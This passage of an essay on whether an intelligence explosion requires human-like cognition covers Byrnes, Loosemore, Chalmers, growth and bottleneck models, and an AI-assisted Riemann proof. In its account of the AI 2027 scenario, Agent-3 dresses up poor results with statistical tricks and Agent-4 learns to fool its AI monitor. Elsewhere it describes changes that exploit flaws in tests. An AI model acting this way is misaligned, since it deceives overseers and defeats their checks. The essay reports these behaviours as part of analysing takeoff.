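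The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

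Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis in his 2025 essay as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof does not undermine his point that a valuable discovery can take a long time. He also suggested that a discovery can be simple but hard to make, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight. So far the Riemann hypothesis is not an example of this, because written versions of Alpöge's proof run to more than 250,000 pages, though a simpler proof may yet turn up.

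The year's results count more against his forecast about LLMs. In 2025 he expected them to remain everyday research aids, like search engines and code editors, rather than become autonomous researchers. Hundreds of new theorems, most of them from one prompt, do not fit that description. The Riemann proof took months of expert guidance, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

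It is harder to say whether Claude built new concepts on top of one another. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so people supplied a great deal of it. Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until mathematicians understand the proof, nobody can tell whether it contains a new theory or combines known methods on a very large scale. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a self-improving AI can use a correct result whether or not anyone understands it.

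The proof's length does weaken the argument from the context window. At ten tokens a line, 17 million lines come to about 170 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window. Claude must have worked on the proof in pieces and stored them in files, and Lean could confirm that each piece was sound. Files and a proof checker can apparently do some of what Byrnes thought would require a brain that changes as it learns.

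Byrnes answers that people invented mathematics without proof checkers, so they must have been able to judge for themselves which ideas were good. He expects a model that trains on its own conclusions to become more confident in its mistakes and get worse over time. He is right that a model can't improve just by training on its own unfiltered output. Even from an unlimited sample, it would learn nothing, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. Any improvement has to come from separating good output from bad. Lean does this for proofs, and experiments do it for other subjects, though more slowly and less reliably.

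The sealed box is therefore a fair test of whether LLMs have everything the brain has, but a fast explosion does not require them to pass it. They would only need to continue AI research from where people have brought it, with experiments to correct their mistakes. AI research is harder to check than a proof but easier than most things, because every training run produces a measurement.

Byrnes's theory supports one of the four readings of the necessity claim, that a fast takeoff needs a brain-like algorithm. Strictly, though, he argues that such an algorithm would be enough for a fast takeoff, not that one is necessary. LLMs are the only alternative he tries to rule out, and that has become harder to do in 2026.

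### Why builders might have to copy the mind

Richard Loosemore reached a similar view for different reasons in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007). He argued that a mind is probably a complex system, meaning that nobody can work out its overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow without running it.

John Conway's Game of Life illustrates the idea. Each square of a grid is either alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid unless something blocks them. The rules include nothing about movement, and it would be very hard to start from the idea of a glider and deduce rules that produce one.

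If concepts in a mind interact in a comparable way, engineers can't derive the parts they need from a definition of intelligence. They would have to try many sets of parts, and nearly all would fail. Loosemore proposed starting from the human mind, the one example known to work. Researchers would build systems close to what psychologists know about human thought, vary the details and see which versions behave intelligently.

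LLMs support the first half of this argument and count against the second. Nobody derived their abilities from first principles, and developers regularly learn what a model can do only after training it. But the search that produced them started from random weights, without a model of human thought. The search did use human text, and it may have succeeded because that text kept it close to the human mind. If so, Loosemore's argument now supports the reading about human-made training data better than the one he intended, about the mechanisms of thought. The search that found the learning rule DiscoRL used neither a model of human thought nor human examples, but the rule only trains game-playing agents, so it is a small counterexample.

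The argument is also about the first machine, not its successors. If a seed AI were a complex system, it too would be unable to calculate which changes to its design would help, so it would have to build variants and test them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It would probably stay near designs that already worked, which might slow it down. But those designs would be its own, and after many rounds they could be very different from ours.

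### Understanding its own design

Four years later, Loosemore named a different requirement in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), written with Ben Goertzel. They argue that the "one absolute prerequisite" for an explosion is an artificial general intelligence smart enough to understand its own design. A robot that could run a household would not qualify. In their account, the explosion starts when an AI can compete with the best researchers at an AI laboratory. Until then, progress depends on how fast and how deeply humans think.

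They think any true general intelligence could meet this requirement, because it would have all the intellectual abilities that people have, and the people who built it would understand its design. That reasoning works for an AI that engineers write by hand, but it is weaker for an LLM, which even its builders only partly understand.

The AI's need to compete with the best researchers supports interpreting "human-like" as having a human breadth of ability. Its need to understand its own design supports interpreting the term as self-understanding, although the AI could get that knowledge by reading its documentation. Neither requirement has much to do with speed. Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a rise to 1,000 times human intelligence that took a century as an explosion of sorts.

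Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, try to make the requirement exact. They begin with John von Neumann, who noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as they are, and sometimes more so. He concluded that below a critical level of complexity each generation is simpler than the last, while above it complexity can be maintained or grow. A machine that reproduces itself needs a working body and a description of that body, which it both follows and copies.

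Self-improvement, they suggest, has a similar threshold, but what matters is whether a system can simulate itself. They build on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Take any computable rule f that turns one program into another. Kleene proved that there is always some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. The self-improver then comes in two steps:

1. Let f mean "simulate this program for up to T steps". The theorem then guarantees a program that simulates itself for up to T steps. The time limit is needed because some programs never stop.
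2. Let f mean "simulate this program, score the result and produce a modified version". The theorem now guarantees a program that tests itself and rewrites itself. Its output can do the same, and so on.

Jiang Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system that starts with this structure can keep modifying itself without human help. They note that the structure does not guarantee improvement, which depends on how the system scores itself and what changes it tries. They also note that the theorem does not show whether any actual LLM has the structure.

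Jiang Zhang and colleagues judge that today's models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can sometimes monitor their own reasoning, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings or the power to change them. The researchers cite studies in which models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse, unless they get external feedback on whether their answers are correct.

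Whether an AI can fully describe and simulate itself depends largely on what counts as the system. A model answering a question can't read its own weights, but an agent with access to the weights file, the training code and enough computers could copy the model, change the copy and test it. That system already has a complete description of itself and a way to simulate itself. It lacks an understanding of why the description works, which Kleene's theorem doesn't cover. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its code without anything like a full model of itself, although it relied on tests that people supplied.

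If the conjecture is right, it supports the reading about self-understanding, but this self-understanding isn't human-like, because no person can simulate or edit their own brain. In this respect, an AI that crossed the threshold would be less like us than an LLM that gives a mistaken account of how it added two numbers.

### Body, environment and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that no brain, natural or artificial, is intelligent on its own. A human brain is adapted to a human body and a human way of life. In an octopus at the bottom of the sea, it might not survive a week. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire language or most of what we think of as human intelligence. Most people with extremely high IQ scores never solve a great problem, because doing so also takes the right circumstances. Much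 of our ability lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and other people.

Chollet concluded that an AI could not cause an intelligence explosion just by redesigning its own brain, because something other than its brain would soon limit it. He was arguing against any intelligence explosion, so his reasoning supports the claim that one needs human-like cognition only if we add that an AI could avoid that limit by sharing our surroundings and culture. In that form, the argument is closest to the reading about human-made training data, but it adds bodies, tools and social contact to the text.

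LLMs support part of this argument. They became broadly capable only after training on a large share of what people have written, and they are much more useful with tools. They also show that an AI can absorb much of human culture without a human body or childhood, though they grasp less well how things feel and move.

But culture can't be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learned some signs but no human language, so the brain that receives the culture matters too. Byrnes points out that deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created one of their own. He doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would ever do the same.

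Nicaraguan Sign Language also gives Chollet some support. It appeared after schools brought many deaf children together in the late 1970s and 1980s, and younger pupils made it more complex. Deaf children who grow up apart from one another usually invent only simple gesture systems. The language seems to have needed both a human way of learning and a community. An AI might not need people for the community, since it could form one with copies of itself.

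## The case that it does not

An intelligence explosion needs something that produces better AI designs and some way to tell that they are better. Neither requirement mentions human thought. The functional argument against the need for human-like cognition starts from this observation:

1. An intelligence explosion is a chain of AI designs, each better than the last at producing the next.
2. To continue the chain, a system has to produce new designs and pick out the better ones.
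3. Any method that does both well enough and fast enough will do, whether or not people think that way.
4. So a fast explosion does not need human-like cognition.

Chalmers gives the strictest version of this argument, in which all that matters is a capacity G that helps a system create others with more G. He adds that this chain of systems could in principle start well below the human level, and mentions the Gödel machine as a theoretical example. But he also says that humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent could.

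The weak point is the phrase "well enough and fast enough". If every method except the brain's were hopelessly slow, a fast explosion would need a brain-like algorithm. The argument establishes only that the definition of an explosion does not include human-like thought. Finding out whether other methods work, and how quickly, requires studying those methods.

### Evolution as an example

Evolution is the standard example of a method that works without thinking. Yudkowsky calls it "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero", yet it produced human intelligence. Chalmers reasons that if an unintelligent process could do this, people should in principle be able to do it much faster by using their intelligence.

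Evolution is good evidence that a search without thought can reach general intelligence, but no evidence that it can do so quickly. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years. A research loop like Karpathy's, at one experiment every five minutes, runs about 105,000 experiments a year. If our ancestors averaged one generation a year, the loop would need nearly 4,800 years to run one experiment for each generation, and each generation tested a whole population at once. Chalmers also allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck. We can't infer how much from our own existence, because observers exist only on planets where evolution succeeded in producing them.

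Evolution is slow partly because, as Yudkowsky points out, mutations change DNA at its lowest level, and selection tests only whole organisms and responds only to conditions that have already occurred. A program could change a whole component at once and test it separately without thinking like a person. Preparing for future conditions takes some understanding of the world, though not necessarily a human kind.

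The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) argues in *Self-improving AI* that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, much as Lenat's program AM stalled after a promising start, because each new structure multiplies the number of possible next steps. It didn't, so Hall infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex. Yudkowsky describes a candidate. Over time, some genes come to control large features of the body, so a small change to one of them can alter many parts in a coordinated way. Hall thinks programmers could probably adapt such a technique to software. It would speed up the search without borrowing from human thought, but nobody has yet made it work at that scale.

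### Methods that can go past the human level

Suppose somebody has built an AI as intelligent as an average person. According to Chalmers, whether a more intelligent one soon follows depends on whether the method used to build the first is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems.

Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy is accurate, greater accuracy only makes it more like the original person. Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved. LLMs have been extendible so far, as developers have made them more capable with more data, more computing power and better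 training methods.

On this view, a close copy of the brain is a poor starting point, because researchers could make one without learning what to change to improve it. Chalmers himself replies that emulated people could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and that researchers could modify them or use them to study how thinking works. A thousand emulated AI researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would do a million researcher-years of thinking in one year, and they might well find an extendible method. Chalmers still holds that such a method would have to take over, since he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. An emulation could therefore be good at improving AI even if the emulation is hard to improve.

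None of this is an objection to Byrnes's brain-like AGI, because researchers would write its learning algorithm instead of copying a brain. It would be a form of machine learning, so it should be extendible. Researchers can accept Chalmers's distinction and still use the brain's principles, as long as they don't copy a brain blindly.

A human-like design might still be a dead end if every small change made it worse. Chalmers considers this unlikely, because minds can vary in so many ways that at least one small change would probably help. Designers could also jump to a very different design that looks promising.

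### Whether people could do it

Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, from which a system can improve itself without limit. A system could be as intelligent as a person and still lack it. Even if people built an AI that was exactly their equal, and that AI built another, it wouldn't follow that either people or the AI could keep building better ones. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and humans may have a ceiling too, though a higher one. Hall notes that individual people don't improve themselves at an accelerating rate, but learn very fast as children and then level off.

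He concludes that universality is possible because the scientific community has it. The community does not die or run out of memory, and it has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas, including some that people are born with, such as the feeling that the ground stays still. A single scientist can get stuck, because a mind has to favour some kinds of explanation over others to learn from limited evidence, and with the wrong bias it may never see the right answer. A community contains many biases, and eventually one of them suits the problem.

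The average person may therefore fall just short of universality. Hall says a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, so we shouldn't rely much on these numbers.

If Hall is right, an AI could think exactly like an ordinary person and never start an intelligence explosion, so thinking like a human would not be enough to cause one. It might not be necessary either, because Hall leaves open the possibility that a more elegant mechanism than a community of human-scale minds could be universal. The evidence for this second point is weaker, because his best example of universality consists entirely of people.

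Hall expected a fairly slow takeoff because he thought it would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Copying one AI now looks like an easy way to create that many, but identical copies would share the same biases. They would need different training or experience to search as widely as a scientific community does.

### What could replace missing human abilities

An AI that lacks some human ability might make up for it with one that people lack. The likely substitutes have different limits:

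- Speed can replace insight when many small steps will solve a problem. Hall calculates that an AI running 1,000 times faster than a person could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But a faster mind with a ceiling only reaches the ceiling sooner.
- Copying can replace rare talent. Once one AI is good at research, there can be 100,000 of it. If none of them can do something essential, more copies may not help.
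- Shared memory can replace much of what people learn through long experience. If every copy has access to the results of every experiment, none has to repeat another's mistakes. This is less useful for a problem unlike any that the copies have seen.
- Tireless testing can replace skill. Yudkowsky's example is the optimising compiler, which an expert may still beat on a short, critical piece of machine code. Programmers nevertheless leave nearly all such work to compilers, which put the same effort into every line and never get bored.

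Yudkowsky thinks an AI could apply this kind of effort to much larger design questions. How far it would get depends on how well it could test the results.

### A weak proposer with a good test

An invented example shows why. Two AIs each spend 30 days trying to improve the same program. The strong proposer has ideas as good as an expert's, and one in five works, but it has only ten ideas in the month. The weak proposer makes nearly random changes, of which one in a thousand works. An automatic test takes one minute and never makes a mistake, so the weak proposer can try 43,200 changes. The expected number of improvements is the number of trials times the success rate:

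- strong proposer: 10 × 0.2 = 2
- weak proposer: 43,200 × 0.001 ≈ 43

If all improvements are equally large and do not get harder to find, the weak proposer wins easily.

Now suppose each test takes a day. The strong proposer can still test all ten of its ideas, but the weak one gets only 30 trials a month and can expect 0.03 improvements from them, or about one every two years and nine months. To do better than the strong proposer, it needs more than 2,000 trials a month, so each test must take less than about 22 minutes.

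A test that passes useless changes can be just as damaging. Suppose the test again takes one minute but also passes 1% of useless changes. The weak proposer now ends up with about 43 real improvements and 432 useless changes. If each useless change does a tenth as much harm as a real improvement does good, the harm cancels the entire gain.

| Test | Net gain, strong proposer | Net gain, weak proposer |
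|---|---|---|
| One minute, always right | 2 | 43 |
| One day, always right | 2 | 0.03 |
| One minute, passes 1% of useless changes | 2 | About 0 |

In general, if a share p of the ideas work and the test passes all of those plus a share f of the rest, the proportion of accepted changes that are real improvements is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Of the accepted changes, 96% are real improvements for the strong proposer, but only 9% are for the weak one. A proposer with worse ideas needs a better test. For even half of the weak proposer's accepted changes to be real, the test must wrongly pass no more than about one in a thousand useless changes.

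If the test's mistakes are random, they are easy to correct. Running the test again on the 475 changes that passed would leave about four useless ones alongside the 43 real improvements. Repetition doesn't help if a change exploits a flaw in the test, for example by recognising the test questions, because that change will pass every time. An AI that tries 43,200 changes is also much more likely to find such a flaw than one that tries ten.

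Evolution combined very weak proposals with a test that was slow but hard to fool, because it selected directly for survival and reproduction. A proof checker is both fast and reliable, which helps explain why AI did so well in mathematics in 2026. In AI research, a short training run on a small model gives a quick score, but finding out whether the same change helps a very large model can take weeks and a lot of hardware.

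An AI's choice of which ideas to try first matters much more when tests are slow. AI researchers call this judgement research taste. The functional argument is therefore most convincing for work with quick, reliable tests. A self-improving AI needs good judgement for other work, but nothing in the example requires it to reach its judgements as a person does.

### An explosion built on language models

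LLMs propose much better changes than random ones because they have learned from human work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed scenario of how LLMs could cause an intelligence explosion, follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. It measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI, including the time it takes to run experiments.

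| Date in the scenario | State of the AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 is very good at well-defined coding tasks but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at running experiments, but only as good at choosing them as a below-average company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research, and few people can still contribute | 10 |
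| September 2027 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, in the version where the company doesn't slow down | Not given |

Agent-3 comes from two breakthroughs. One lets the model pass vectors back to itself instead of writing out all its reasoning in words, as Meta's small Coconut model did. The other is a cycle with two steps:

1. The model gets extra time, tools and help from other copies, so that it produces better answers than it could alone. The company keeps the best ones.
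2. Training teaches the model to reach answers like these quickly and directly. The improved model then goes back to the first step.

AlphaGo learned in roughly this way. The cycle works first on tasks with checkable answers, such as code, and later on tasks with less clear-cut answers, once the models can judge them well enough.

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms is only 4 times faster, because other parts of research become the bottleneck. The company then uses its coders to build training exercises for skills that Agent-3 lacks, including research taste and working in large teams. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people. They make a year's progress on algorithms every week, and would go faster with more computing power for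 experiments.

OpenBrain also has tests that are easy to fool. Agent-3 uses statistical tricks to make poor results look exciting, and Agent-4 learns to look good to the older AI that checks it. In the scenario, this harms the AIs' honesty and goals more than their research, because the company can check well-defined technical work much more easily than an AI's goals.

Nothing up to this point needs a brain-like algorithm. Agent-3 draws on its knowledge of the human brain when it helps design Agent-4, but Agent-4 still uses computing power about 4,000 times less efficiently than a brain. Byrnes expects brain-like efficiency to start the takeoff, but in *AI 2027*, AI begins to approach that efficiency only once the takeoff is well under way.

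### How the forecast has changed

When they published the scenario in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for general AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the five, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

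- In July 2025 they made changes that pushed back their median date for an AI that codes better than any human by a year and a half.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, this implied a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They later raised the figure to about 75%.
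- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly, after adding a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by more than the scenario had assumed for that date, and put reality five months ahead of it. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

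The last revision was large for a three-month period. Even the most aggressive version of their August model put the chance of the speed-up they now estimate at less than 4%. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the same report implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. The dates are clearly uncertain, but the acceleration itself comes from LLMs, so at least the early part of the process doesn't seem to need a brain-like algorithm.

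The scenario needs human-made data to get started, but relies on it less and less once the process is running. OpenBrain's models first learn from roughly all the text on the internet, and the company then pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks. By March 2027, data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data day and night.

The scenario also depends on broad ability. Superhuman coding alone raises OpenBrain's multiplier only to 4, and it reaches 50 after the AIs learn to choose experiments and work together. In June, research would still slow to half its speed without the last human researchers. Chalmers suggested that programming ability might be enough to amplify itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect such ability to speed up research considerably, but in their scenario the explosion happens only once an AI can do the rest of a researcher's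 job.

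## What sets the speed of an explosion

How fast an AI improves depends on how much effort goes into improving it and how hard it is to improve. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes this as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by the developers or by the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence by a further step. Similarity to human thought isn't a term in the fraction, so it can change the speed only by changing one of these two. Byrnes, for example, expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks brain-like AI will have very low recalcitrance.

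Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through two cases in which the AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and people add a constant amount. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises with intelligence, the AI eventually gains a fixed amount each year. Benthall treats the exponential case as the intelligence explosion, but exponential growth can be slow. The world economy, for example, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, at a few per cent a year.

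Benthall expects recalcitrance to be high, because intelligence depends on prediction and an AI can do little to improve its predictions by itself. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't choose better starting assumptions without evidence, which has to come from outside. But these limits need not slow an AI down until it gets close to them, and today's AI agents already run experiments and use more hardware when companies supply it. Benthall's point about starting assumptions is more useful here, because human text gives an LLM a huge number of good ones. A seed AI that learned without human text would have to acquire them by experiment, so it might be harder to improve at first.

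### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether an AI that spends thought on improving its own thinking gets enough back to keep going. He uses the number k from nuclear physics, which played the same part in the domino model earlier, and describes three cases:

- In a fizzle, k is below 1. Suppose w units of work bring only log(w) units of improvement. A million units of work then bring about 14. Reinvesting those 14 adds only about 0.00001 more.
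- In a combustion, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up over a period that gives people some time to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
- In an explosion, k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers. It doesn't have to wait for anybody to build a new chip factory.

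Yudkowsky favours the third case because human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each large gain in intelligence, and because an AI could enlarge and speed up its own mind, which people have never been able to do. He calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". That evidence is also weak when applied to software, since a step that is easy for evolution may be hard for engineers.

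Yudkowsky's account of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction shows why k alone doesn't determine speed. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms, and because the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them, it doubled only every two minutes. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Any chain of improvements also has a delay between one round and the next, so the same return can produce a slow or a very fast process, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

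### A growth model

Economists have an equation for returns of this kind. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress, and Ord explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive it is
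- λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, a team of fixed size makes 43% slower percentage progress after A has doubled.

Once AIs do the research, better software also means more researchers. With a fixed amount of computing power C, an AI that is twice as efficient can run as twice as many copies, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

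growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
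| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 20 years | 81 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the first row, A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because something the model leaves out will stop the rise first. The model could still be right about much of the rise.

A modest difference in either β or λ therefore separates a takeoff from a slowdown. If β is 0.8 but adding researchers brings lower returns, so that λ is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last.

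The model describes a growing number of AI workers, which Ord points out is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower limit, because the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter. However, L = C × A assumes that every copy is "human-like" in breadth of ability, able to do everything a human researcher does. If the AI lacks some of those abilities, just as many copies can run, but each extra copy adds less than the one before, and the model no longer gives the right answer.

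### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their models in steps. Ord therefore adds the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI to a better one. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, growth may be extremely fast but stays finite at every date.

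In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that take over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years their speed is infinite. The example assumes that only thinking takes time, but real chips also have to be made in a factory.

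Suppose each generation doubles an AI's ability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. With no minimum time per generation, there would be infinitely many generations in five years. If a generation can't take less than a month, the AI reaches that limit after about 17 generations, or 50 months. From then on, its ability grows exponentially at a steady but frightening rate, doubling every month.

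Ord thinks it plausible that progress would start at human researchers' pace, then accelerate as AIs take over and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady rate. Eventually it would flatten out, perhaps at the limits of intelligence itself, but possibly much earlier, at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data.

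The rounds also differ in length. Developing the next method of making chips takes decades and training a large model takes months, while an agent can rewrite the code around itself in seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because they change so little of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves an agent's code but not the underlying model, is one such loop.

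Human-like learning could make an intelligence explosion much faster. LLMs need so much data that a full training run occupies a data centre for a long time. An AI that learned from as little data as a child does might train in far less time, and each test of a new idea would take less computing too. An LLM-based company has to shorten its rounds of improvement in other ways, such as building on an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

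### The part that does not speed up

Suppose that AI makes 90% of research work instant and leaves the rest as it is. A project that took ten weeks now takes one, so the whole speeds up tenfold, and no further progress on the 90% can help. The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | That share is instant |
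|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI lacks some human-like ability, the work that needs it could be the 10% of research that AI can't speed up. Judging which experiment matters is the obvious candidate. If that judgement takes a person one week in every ten, and no AI can do it, then research can't go more than ten times as fast, even with a million AI programmers.

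This is the best argument that a fast explosion needs human breadth, but it proves less than it seems to. A tenfold speed-up would still mean a decade of progress every year, which Ord warns could be dangerously fast even if progress never accelerated again. The limit rules out only a runaway process, and only while the ability is missing. Once judgement takes up all the remaining time, making it twice as fast doubles the speed of the whole project, so a company has a strong reason to concentrate on it.

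An AI can also compensate for a missing ability. Yudkowsky notes that a rational agent tries to get round obstacles, whereas a pile of uranium will not push the control rod back out. In the earlier example, a weak proposer made up for poor ideas with many quick tests, but this takes computing power. If one of ten possible experiments holds the answer, a researcher with perfect judgement runs one, while an AI that tries them in random order needs five and a half on average. If it has enough hardware to run all ten at once, it loses no time. With 10,000 possible experiments, it would need about 5,000 on average, which is probably too many to be practical.

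The slowest step can also be one that no kind of mind can avoid. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discusses how science can check the large number of ideas that AI will generate, and describes checking as the new bottleneck. A laboratory test or training run takes time no matter who thought of it, though better judgement reduces the number of tests a project needs.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

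Amdahl's law assumes that nobody can do more of one kind of work to make up for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how far AI companies can substitute thinking for computing power. They model research as a combination of the two and estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, research needs both, and whichever is scarce holds it back.

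As an illustration, suppose that both matter equally, computing power stays the same, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking.

| σ | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Research effort doubles, almost | Research effort doubles |
| 1 | 10 times the effort | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times the effort | No limit |

If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is that λ must be greater than β, as in the growth model. They cite earlier research by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that this is possible but that the evidence is mixed. If σ is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a human team of fixed size could then have caused an explosion without AI.

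Whitfill and Wu use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have bought much more computing power per researcher. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 2.58, so more thinking could speed up research considerably even without more computing power.

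Another version of the estimate assumes that an idea has to work at nearly the size of the best current models before anyone can trust it. As the models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so companies buy more just to keep running the same number. Under this assumption, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

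These estimates are far apart, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and that number is what the estimate is about. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

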